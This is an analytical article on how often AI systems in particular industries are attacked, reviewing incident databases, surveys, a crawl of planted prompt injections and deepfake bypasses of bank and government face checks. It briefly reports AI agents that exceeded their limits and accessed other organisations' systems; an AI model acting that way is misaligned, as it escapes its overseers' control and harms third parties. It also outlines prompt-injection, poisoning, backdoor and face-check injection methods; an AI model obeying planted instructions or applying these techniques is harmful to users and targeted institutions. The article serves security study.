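# Attacks on AI systems in particular industries: how common they are, why attackers choose them and what gets reported

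## What counts as an attack aimed at one industry's AI

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make a deployed system misbehave, leak data, stop working or serve someone without authorisation. A deployed system is an AI model together with the software, data and permissions that an organisation uses with it in real work. At a bank that lets new customers enrol by selfie, for example, the system includes the model that compares the selfie with an identity card, the app that takes the picture, the customer records and the power to open an account. The permissions often matter more than the model. A language model is much more useful to an attacker inside an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as sending messages, running code or making payments, than when it can only chat.

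Banks, hospitals, insurers, recruiters and software firms all run AI systems, and outsiders attack those systems. An attack on a hospital's chatbot may be aimed at healthcare, or it may be opportunistic, meaning that the attacker took whatever vulnerable system was within reach and would have accepted one in any other industry. Telling the two apart requires a few terms.

### The main ways of attacking an AI system

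In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a model misjudges it. In the textbook example, a computed change to a photograph of a panda, too faint for a person to notice, makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. Attackers outside the laboratory seem to use cruder methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to get past it. The alterations were cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in academic papers.

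Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It works because the operator's instructions, the user's question and any web page the model fetches all reach it as text through the same channel, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form meant for names and addresses.

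An injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text in. The best-known use is a jailbreak, which gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to block. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the victim is often the person using the system. An indirect attacker only has to put the text somewhere an AI system will read it, and does not need an account with the victim or any knowledge of who the victim is.

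Poisoning means planting false or hostile content in the data or memory on which an AI system relies. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for attacks on training, the stage at which a model learns from examples. Some publishers of training data distribute a list of web addresses instead of the contents, so an attacker can buy a domain on the list and change what the site holds. An attacker may also use poisoning to install a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen trigger appears. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, extends the term to an agent's stored memory and to outside data that the agent consults while it works. The wider sense suits industry better, because a company that has never trained a model still keeps documents that its assistant relies on. However, it blurs the border with prompt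 injection, because a hostile instruction in a company's document store is arguably both.

An attacker can steal access to an AI service without tricking the model. The attacker obtains a password or an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use the service at the owner's expense, and then uses the service like any paying customer. Security professionals call this "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs). Business Standard (2026) reports a case from the security firm CrowdStrike. In May 2026, an intruder with a compromised cloud account found that access to the AI models was blocked, obtained temporary credentials and higher permissions, and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

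Specialists in AI security often leave this kind of theft out. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists eleven types of attack and assumes that ordinary defences against unauthorised access are already in place. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI to conventional cybersecurity. This division is sensible for people who study models, but it excludes too much for anyone studying what happens to real companies. Pustozerova and colleagues note that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheap and reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen credentials, to sophisticated attacks on the model itself.

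Supply-chain compromise is also on their list of methods that take few resources. The attacker reaches victims through a component or service they get from the same supplier. Software has always had this problem, and AI adds models, datasets and plugins to what a company takes from third parties. Kiribuchi and colleagues explain that some file formats for AI models can carry executable code by design. An attacker can therefore upload a model to a public repository, and the code runs when someone loads it. A backdoor can also be in the model's parameters, and researchers have found that some backdoors survive the further training customers do to adapt a model to their work. One tampered component can end up in a bank, a clinic and a games studio without the attacker having chosen any of them.

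### Attacks that use AI, and failures without an attacker

A criminal who clones a finance director's voice and phones the accounts department is using AI to attack a company that may own no AI itself. This is an AI-enabled attack, and it calls for different defences from an attack on an AI system. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, which gives guidance to organisations, treats securing AI systems and stopping AI-enabled attacks as separate areas of work.

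An attack can belong to both categories. If a fraudster uses AI to generate a fake face and a face-matching model accepts it, AI was both the tool and the target. If the same face persuades a clerk on a video call, AI was only the tool. It therefore helps to ask whether the attacker fooled a person or an AI system.

Published figures often do not make this distinction. *Position*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, compares nine databases and collections of AI incidents and finds that six include attacks carried out with AI. Most of those six group them with attacks on AI systems and harms unrelated to security. The total from such a source could rise entirely because of deepfake scams, with no change in how often anyone attacks a company's AI.

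Accidents also add to the totals. The OECD, whose definitions much of this field uses, treats an AI incident as an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred, whether or not anyone intended it. An airline chatbot that invents a refund policy and a hiring model that rates women lower can both qualify. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders.

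Some recent cases are hard to place in either category. Pustozerova and colleagues point to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which the companies' own agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The intrusions were real, but no outsider had attacked the AI and no criminal was using it, so these cases count as failures rather than attacks on AI.

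### Vulnerabilities, proofs of concept and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. A proof of concept is a demonstration by researchers that an attack works, with no real victim. An incident is an event in which an attack occurred. Because an attack is an attempt, a failed one still counts as an incident.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) makes nearly the same distinction for software in general. It keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out the evidence required for a listing. An attacker's attempt qualifies even if it fails or hits a decoy machine set up by defenders. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not qualify.

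Attackers use only a small share of known vulnerabilities, so counting every vulnerability as an attack would greatly overstate the number of attacks. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive to federal agencies, a study of data going back to 2019 found that attackers had used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. In a newer count by the security vendor Black Kite, roughly 800 of the more than 48,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 were exploited, which is under 2%. These figures cover all software, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for AI. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities would be a poor source for the AI ratio, because an entry needs an official vulnerability number and evidence that somebody ran malicious code, whereas a prompt injection can be a few sentences of ordinary English.

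Bieringer and colleagues use "incident" less strictly. They adopt a standard cybersecurity definition that covers events that could endanger a system, even if they don't, and they include findings from red-teaming, where testers play the attacker with the owner's consent. This broader definition is useful for learning about weaknesses but less helpful for learning about attackers. When a research team fools a hospital's image classifier, the result is good evidence that the classifier can be fooled. But the team probably chose hospitals because they seemed interesting to study, so the result doesn't show what criminals want from them.

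### Three tests of sector targeting

"Targeted" already has two meanings in security, and neither is about industries. Trend Micro's *Understanding Targeted Attacks* explains the everyday meaning, which is a deliberate and persistent campaign, usually against a single organisation. In the technical literature on evasion, a targeted attack is one where the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model will give. A spy who spends a year getting into one bank is running a targeted attack in the everyday sense, but may have no interest in banking. A gang that tries the same trick on every insurer in the country has selected an industry, though it is hardly selective about companies.

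The idea of a threat that belongs to some trades and not others is an old one. Verizon's *Data Breach Digest* observed of ordinary data breaches that some patterns, such as lost and stolen equipment, are everybody's problem, while others, such as devices that skim payment cards, concern only some organisations. A sector-targeted attack on AI is one whose victim or method the attacker chose because of the industry in which the AI system works. Three questions help to identify it:

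- Victim: did the attacker choose the victim for its industry?
- Method: did the attacker build the method for that industry's systems?
- Payoff: does the thing that the attacker stands to gain exist only in that industry?

An attack counts as sector-targeted if it passes either the victim test or the method test, but passing the payoff test alone is not enough. An attacker who breaks into a server at random and finds patient records has gained something only medicine holds, but did not go looking for it. The payoff test is still useful because attackers seldom explain themselves, and what they took is often easier to establish than what they intended. Without a confession or a court file, the victim test usually relies on a run of victims in the same industry, which is weak evidence if nobody knows how many AI systems that industry uses.

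Suppose a fraudster generates a moving face to match a stolen identity card, shows it to a bank's identity check and opens an account. The attack meets the victim test because the fraudster wanted a bank account. It nearly meets the payoff test, because only banks and a few similar businesses can provide an account in someone else's name that can be used to borrow or to move stolen money. It is further from meeting the method test, because the technique is built for remote face checks, which many organisations in several industries now use. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, describe people using masks, deepfakes and pictures of others against ID.me, a verification service for US state agencies, to claim unemployment benefits. The attack still counts as sector-targeted because it meets the victim test.

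Suppose that a thief finds the key to a hospital's chatbot and resells it to people who want computing time at someone else's expense. This fails all three tests. Thieves gather such keys in bulk, and the hospital may be one entry among many. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses one collection of stolen data, released in August 2026, that came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained dozens of valid API keys. The buyers' purposes may also have nothing to do with medicine. Claims Journal (2025) reports that members of Storm-2139, a network that Microsoft took to court, collected customers' logins from public sources and sold access to their AI services, along with instructions for making harmful content. The output included fake intimate images of celebrities. A tally by victim's industry would still record the hospital's loss as an attack on healthcare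 AI. If the thief had instead used the key to read patients' conversations and blackmail them, the gain would have come from medical information, and a second hospital among the thief's victims would start to suggest that the thief was choosing hospitals deliberately.

The last example is a hidden instruction on a public web page that tells any AI assistant reading it to recommend a certain online shop. An insurer's assistant happens to read it while looking up the price of a replacement boiler. The attacker had never heard of the insurer, wrote nothing that depends on how insurance works and would profit as much from any other reader. The attack therefore fails all three tests, even if the assistant puts the shop's name in a customer's claim file. It would pass all three if the instruction were in the paperwork of a claim and told the assistant to approve the payment, although both versions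 are indirect prompt injection.

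## What incident databases, surveys and web measurements show

The published figures do not show which industry's AI systems attackers target most. Several of them count news stories, companies that had already suffered a breach, or web pages containing hostile text. They are informative about other things, such as what people plant on the web for AI systems to read and how often those systems follow it.

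### Incident databases

The largest collection is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports into events. It has grown fast, with more than 4,500 entries in June 2025, according to Bieringer and colleagues. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, drew 7,027 entries from it. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit group maintains, is smaller. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, based on 5,499 separate reports.

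In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined these two with a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository. After removing duplicates and OECD monitor entries where no harm had occurred, they were left with 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them.

Those 9,001 incidents include AI incidents of every kind, such as car crashes and deepfake advertisements as well as hijacked chatbots. Allmendinger and colleagues gave each incident a risk type, and one type covers security weaknesses. However, their broader category of "system failures" combines systems that were attacked with systems that were merely wrong or unreliable. The labels in the underlying databases can also mislead. For one incident at Meta, the AI Incident Database lists the hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as deployers of it, alongside Meta.

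Nearly all of this material comes from the news, which favours large companies and stories in English. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the incidents. A count by industry would therefore put technology far ahead, but it would be hard to tell how much of that lead was due to attackers, because these companies make widely used systems and reporters follow them closely.

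The AI Incident Database is difficult to sort by industry. Krawczyk and colleagues found that its sector labels are optional and that contributors fill them in inconsistently. They cite a ranking from a related project, the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, which classifies the harm in each incident. The most affected areas include information and communication, transport, law enforcement, public administration, health and social work, and retail. However, the ranking covers harms of all kinds, not only attacks. Transport and law enforcement are probably on the list because of self-driving cars and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, and finance's absence is weak evidence of how often anyone attacks a bank's AI.

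Security-focused collections are much smaller. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. In June 2025 it included 31 case studies, drawn from research papers as well as the news, so some may be proofs of concept. Krawczyk and colleagues also cite a study that found 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database together. If that count is roughly complete, attacks make up a small part of the big databases.

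Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* that published incidents leave out crucial information about the company and what it used the AI for, which makes attackers' motives hard to study. To improve on this record, they added new incidents to the published ones and ended up with 32. Many stemmed from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. The sample is too small to compare industries, since even an equal split across eight industries would leave only four incidents in each.

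One security firm has nonetheless published a share by industry. In Adversa AI's *Top AI Security Incidents* (2025), technology companies account for 35.3% of documented incidents. The decimal place suggests a large dataset, but the figure is almost certainly 6 divided by 17. Adversa AI's launch announcement for the report mentions 17 case studies, and another of its headline figures, 70.6% for generative AI, is 12 out of 17. (The web page for the report says 16 cases, but no whole number out of 16 gives either percentage.)

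Adding or removing one technology company would change the share by about six percentage points. The 17 cases are also not a random sample, because Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI, picked them as instructive. Even if they were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 59%. Adversa AI also mentions airline chatbots among its examples, but the best-known airline case, in which a chatbot invented a refund policy, involved no attacker.

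Incident lists often mix different kinds of events. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* summarises a round-up of incidents from early 2026 by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The round-up includes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used chatbots as tools, a weakness that researchers found in a Google cloud service, and a breach at a company that supplies data for training AI. Anyone counting these incidents by sector would put the Mexican breach under government, although nothing in the article suggests that the attackers touched the agencies' own AI systems.

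### Surveys of companies

Surveys can pick up attacks that never reached the news. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, most of them at organisations in the United States and Europe. It tested whether industry makes a difference, but it predates companies' widespread use of chatbots and agents, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

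Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. When asked about the worst case, only five of the 24 described a clear attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches that may have had nothing to do with AI, and four described ordinary security incidents, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave no usable detail.

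Even the five reported cases are doubtful. Two involved self-driving vehicles that had misread images, and the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused this on purpose. A third was a vague report of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the fourth, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In the fifth, workers labelling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

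The paper reports that none of three factors predicted an organisation's exposure to attacks: its size, its industry or how long it had used machine learning. But it tested only two industries, comparing the 18 respondents in healthcare, and then the 15 in IT security, with all the others. No other industry had enough respondents. Finance and insurance, for example, had about seven.

Neither comparison found a statistically significant difference. The usual standard is a p-value below 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the labels of the two groups. Going by the group sizes, the IT security workers averaged about 1.0 circumventions each, against 0.44 for the rest (p = 0.27). The healthcare workers averaged 0.44, against 0.51 for the rest (p = 0.93). IT security workers thus reported more than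 twice as many circumventions as others. With only 15 of them, the test could not rule out chance, but that is far from showing that industry doesn't matter.

The IT security workers rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference (attacks that reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data) as more relevant to their work than other respondents did. Grosse and colleagues had expected membership inference to worry healthcare workers in particular, because they handle highly sensitive records, but found no significant difference.

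The best-known recent figures come from IBM, which sponsors an annual study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The figure in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) is a share of 600 organisations that had all suffered a data breach of some kind, so the share among organisations in general is presumably lower. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) put the figure at more than 20% of 602 breached organisations.

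Some of this apparently steep rise could come from companies getting better at noticing breaches. In 2025, a further 8% of organisations did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI in this way. If all of them had been breached, the 2025 figure would have been 21%.

IBM's category is also broad. In 2026 the most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). Both are weaknesses in the software around a model. In 2025, 97% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. These findings fit the preference for low-effort methods that Pustozerova and colleagues describe, but they don't show that the attackers cared about the victim's industry.

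IBM's announcement does not split the 20% by industry. IBM reports that 62% of AI-enabled attacks hit critical infrastructure, with financial services and energy the worst affected. In its data, AI-enabled attacks are mostly deepfake impersonation and malware made with AI, not attacks on the victims' own AI systems, so the 62% can't be used to break down the 20%. IBM's critical infrastructure category includes finance, telecommunications and healthcare, among others. If about 62% of the organisations in the study were in that category, the figure would not show that attackers prefer it.

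### Instructions planted on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched for attacks directly instead of relying on reports. They could do this because researchers can find indirect prompt injections that are on public web pages.

The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Many matches were harmless because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases, so the researchers checked the matches by grouping and manual inspection. They also looked for known phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Of 31,206 candidates from all three sources, they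 confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for an AI system.

Only the Common Crawl search can show how common such instructions are, because the other two searches targeted pages that contained them. The Common Crawl search found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight in every million pages and one in about 87,000 hosts. The true number is higher because the method misses wording that is not on the phrase list, text in most other languages, text inside images, anything behind a login, and sites that show the hostile text only to AI visitors.

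Most of the instructions were hidden from human readers. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or the headers that a server sends with the page. Many of the others were hidden by styling, such as tiny type or text the same colour as the background. When the researchers loaded the pages that still existed in January 2026, they found only 236 instructions that a person could see.

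Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by apparent aim. One instruction can have several aims, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Telling it to produce random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Forbidding it to use the page for training |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Asking any AI to include a telltale phrase in its reply |
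| Unclear | 2,632 | Telling it to drop its task and do something else |
| Promote something | 1,521 | Asking for a good review, a citation or a high ranking |
| Steal data | 13 | Asking it to reveal its hidden instructions or secret keys |

The main targets are crawlers and scrapers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. The instructions come mostly from website owners. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 80.6% of them, people who post content such as job advertisements on someone else's platform had placed 17.6%, and 1.8% came from users' comments. Much of this looks like a dispute between publishers and AI companies over copying. A website owner who tells a scraper to print random numbers is deliberately making an AI system misbehave, which is strictly speaking an attack, but few people would consider it a crime against an industry.

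A smaller number of instructions are aimed at AI systems with particular jobs. Some are meant to make AI search engines promote a product or a source, and 48 are meant to get a job candidate a better assessment from recruitment software. The search also found 13 attempts at data theft on 10 hosts, mostly aimed at customer-support assistants, which may have access to customer records and internal systems. Nine were requests for the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and only four were for secrets such as keys or private data. These are small numbers for such a large search, although an attacker who wanted a specific company's secrets would more likely send an email or a support request than leave instructions on a public page for months.

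The totals also overstate how many people are involved. Just 54 templates (sentences that recur with small changes) account for 95% of the instructions. One website contained 541 of the 542 instructions to cite their source as an authority.

The researchers tested 100 different instructions from the collection by asking 13 language models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

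Models followed the hidden instruction 3.9% of the time when given a page as plain text (8% for small models), 1.1% with the page's code left in, and 0.2% with the full server response. The code probably helps because it shows that the text was in a hidden part of the page. Part of the drop, however, occurred because pages in these longer formats often exceeded the model's input limit, so it failed before producing anything useful. Models sometimes warned about the instruction, but in six trials a model identified the attack and complied anyway.

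The trials were a mild test because the models only wrote summaries and had no tools or permissions. The results can't show how often an agent would go on to send an email or make a payment. Even a low rate can matter to a company whose agent reads thousands of pages a day.

Among popular sites in the study, planted instructions were more common on those about job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services, and less common on those about banking and air travel. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the first group is "likely disproportionately targeted", but their own figures on who plants the text cast doubt on this. The rates are for sites that carry the instructions, whereas the victim is whoever sends an AI system to read them. A bank has little reason to put hostile text on its own pages, so the low rate for banking sites doesn't show what a bank's AI assistant encounters on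 other sites.

Planted instructions may have become more common since the October 2025 crawl. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis, also of Common Crawl, that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. They add that Google did not estimate how common the injections were, and a 32% rise from a very low level would still leave them rare.

### Adjusting for exposure

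Suppose that someone did produce a clean list of attacks on AI systems, with the victim's industry marked for each. It would still mislead, because industries differ in how much AI they have for anyone to attack. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes together at least three things: how many AI systems are in use, how often each use leads to harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report it. For attacks it helps to split the last of these in two, since a victim may miss an attack or may notice it and keep quiet:

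public reports = exposure × attack rate × share detected × share published

Exposure is the number of AI systems an industry uses, and the attack rate is the number of attacks per system in a given period. An industry can top the list because any one of the four factors is large.

Suppose software companies run half of all deployed AI systems and account for 35 of 100 reported attacks, while finance runs a tenth of the systems and accounts for 15 of the attacks. Dividing an industry's share of the attacks by its share of the systems gives its relative rate. A rate of 1 means that the two shares are equal.

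| Industry | Share of AI systems | Share of reported attacks | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 35% | 0.7 |
| Finance | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| All others | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |

Software has more than twice as many reported attacks as finance, but finance has about twice as many per AI system. The per-system rate is more useful to a company deciding how well to protect its AI, because it is closer to the risk to any one system.

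The relative rate is still only an approximation, because it also depends on the share of attacks that each industry detects and publishes. If that share were twice as large in finance as in software, we would have to halve finance's rate from 1.5 to 0.75 for a fair comparison, which would make it nearly the same as software's 0.7. The rate is also uncertain because the list contains only 100 attacks. Finance's count of 15 is compatible with a true relative rate between about 0.9 and 2.4.

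By the same arithmetic, Adversa AI's 35.3% for technology companies could mean that they get more or less than their share, depending on how many of the world's AI systems they run. Their relative rate would be 1.4 if they ran a quarter of those systems and 0.7 if they ran half.

Existing surveys of AI adoption don't supply the missing number because they count firms rather than AI systems. Statistical agencies, including the US Census Bureau and Eurostat, ask businesses whether they use AI and publish the answers by industry. A restaurant whose owner writes menus with a chatbot counts as one AI user, and so does a bank that runs hundreds of models for fraud detection, lending and customer service. A more useful number for studying attacks would be how many systems outsiders can reach that also have access to something valuable, but nobody seems to publish it.

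Adjusting for exposure is possible where a company publishes figures on use. Working mostly from figures released by OpenAI, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million conversations in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations in which users sought support about self-harm grew faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such a response fell from about 60% to about 33%.

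They could not do the same for cyberattacks and classed the trend as impossible to determine. People who use a chatbot appear in its maker's statistics, whereas "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". They could produce an estimate for fraud with cloned voices only by dividing by the number of people a criminal might have called, which they consider a weak substitute for the number criminals actually tried to deceive.

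## Fake faces against identity checks in banking and government

A court case can show what one attacker wanted, even in an industry where nobody can count the attacks. The clearest examples come from banks and government offices that check identities remotely. A fraudster who fools their face-matching software immediately gets something valuable, such as a bank account, a registered company or a legally valid signature.

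### How a remote identity check works

A remote identity check replaces a visit to a bank branch or government office. The customer photographs a passport or identity card, then takes a selfie or a short video. Software reads the document and checks it for signs of forgery, and a face-matching model scores how similar the portrait on the document is to the selfie. The customer passes if the score is above a threshold.

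A match proves little by itself, because someone with a stolen identity card also has a picture of its owner. Many checks therefore add a liveness test, meant to show that a living person is in front of the camera. In the version SecurityBrief US describes, the app prompts the user to make certain movements or gestures, and software checks the images and motion for signs of spoofing.

Face verification is often split between a phone, which takes the pictures, and a server, which checks them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) calls this "cross-side" verification. The server can check only what the phone sends, and the person being verified controls the phone.

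A fraudster can forge the document, for example by putting a new portrait on someone else's identity card. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows a real camera a mask or a face on a screen. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds the app a prepared image or video. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains the difference between presentation and injection attacks. Injection is probably the harder problem for a bank, because the video has none of the glare or visible edges of a filmed screen.

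iProov, a company that sells identity checks, has demonstrated an injection attack with widely available face-swap tools. MITRE added the demonstration to its ATLAS catalogue in December 2025, as reported by Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banking term for identity checks.) iProov's testers worked in a test environment, so this is a proof of concept. Criminals had been doing much the same thing for years.

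### The Shanghai invoice fraud

The best-known case is a tax fraud in Shanghai that became public in 2021. Chinese businesses lower their tax by documenting their costs with official invoices, so there is a market for invoices for sales that never happened. The gang behind the fraud needed registered companies to issue them, and registering one on a government platform required passing a face check as the registrant.

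Lan (2021), in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, a report for the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph, describes how the gang did this. Members who specialised in face checks bought portraits and identity details for 30 yuan each, less than five US dollars. They animated the portraits to nod and blink, then used an altered phone to supply the video in place of the camera's picture. They also beat the face check on an app that manages electronic business licences and registered a clerk for each company there. The invoice sellers used the licence under the clerk's name.

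In January 2021, prosecutors announced that they had charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been running the fraud since 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. Prosecutors found the fake faces through the invoice case, as Yuan (2021) reports in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, so the face checks do not seem to have flagged the fraud. The court jailed two people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan (about $10,800), according to Zhu in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*.

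The figure usually given for the case, more than 500 million yuan (about $76 million), is the face value of the invoices. The gang must have earned much less, because no buyer would pay more for a fake invoice than the tax it saves. English-language databases report the face value as the gang's takings. The entry in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the pair "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million", and PromptRiskDB has the same sentence in its copy of the ATLAS record. Both also describe the attack as a way into the local government's tax system, but according to Lan, the face checks were at company registration and in the licence app.

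### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In May 2024, the Dutch finance minister told a member of parliament that a face-recognition attack then in the news had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024). In 2025, a man from Amsterdam opened dozens of accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks.

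A man got past ABN AMRO's identity check with doctored images of his own face, according to DutchNews.nl's report on the court hearing, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The bank asked applicants for a selfie and a photo of an identity document. Some of the documents came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat and sent a copy of their identity card when asked. The bank began investigating after one application combined a woman's document with a man's selfie. The man told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes and that someone else had made them after taking over his computer remotely.

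The court convicted him in June 2026. He had opened 47 accounts and was sentenced to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to a report by the broadcaster NOS in Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports that he must also pay the bank just over €13,000, or about €280 per account. Other people may have lost far more. The accounts were used for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank, according to the newspaper De Stentor, summarised in Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026). His success rate can't be calculated without the number of applications that the bank refused.

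A man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to pass a financial platform's face check and get into 23 existing accounts. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) records that he stole 15,996 yuan and received four and a half years in prison. That is about 700 yuan ($100) per account. He got into one account for every 85,000 or so people in his data, although he may have tried only a small fraction of them.

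The best count of attempts comes from Spanish police, who arrested a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate 30 people at a company that issues digital certificates, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). People use these certificates to prove their identity online and sign documents with legal effect, so a false one could be used to deceive many other organisations. The suspect allegedly used forged documents, deepfake tools and a lighting rig that imitated the documents' security features. His face-changing software then failed briefly and showed his real face to the verification camera. The checks took place over live video, and if only an employee judged them, this was not an attack on an AI system.

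The known losses in the Dutch and Nanjing cases are small compared with those from frauds that use AI to deceive people. In 2026, fraudsters took €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram through AI impersonation (McConvey, 2026, *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*). They did not have to beat a face check, but a total for "deepfake fraud against banks" would include this loss, which is about 7,000 times the ABN AMRO compensation.

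### Whether the industry was the target

The three tests of sector targeting give different results for people who use a false identity than for people who supply the fake faces.

| Case | Victim chosen for its industry? | Method built for that industry? | Gain available only there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai invoices | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| ABN AMRO accounts | Yes | No | Nearly |
| Nanjing accounts | Probably | No | Nearly |
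| Spanish certificates (alleged) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suppliers of fake face videos | No | No | No |

The Shanghai gang needed companies that could issue invoices, and only the state registers companies. Its method passes the second test partly because the trick with the clerk depended on how Chinese business licences work. The ABN AMRO fraudster needed accounts that could receive stolen money. He may have stayed with one bank because he kept passing its check. Even so, 47 accounts at a bank are hard to explain as an opportunistic attack.

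The suppliers had no such preference. The specialists in the Shanghai case told investigators that they had beaten face checks on government, security, finance, payment and consumer service apps, charging 25 to 300 yuan each time. According to Yuan, prosecutors confirmed to the press that the group had used the same technique for other customers. In April 2021, police in Hefei broke up a gang that sold animated face videos for 2 to 10 yuan each. Buyers could use them to register phone cards and payment accounts, according to Xinhua Viewpoint's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022). At those prices, attacking an account can be profitable even if it is worth only a few dollars.

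Some of the demand came from outside finance and government. A manager at a security firm told Lan about employees who paid a hacker 30 yuan a month to clock them in by exploiting weaknesses in the attendance app's face check.

One explanation for this wide reach is that companies buy similar checks. Zhang Xudong, a product manager at the Chinese security firm RealAI, told Lan that the industry relied on a few fixed and very similar methods. RealAI's researchers made a pair of patterned glasses from a single photograph and used them to unlock 19 models of smartphone in 15 minutes. They also got past the face checks of more than ten financial and government apps. This was a proof of concept, and Zhang said most real attacks were still attempts to fool the liveness test.

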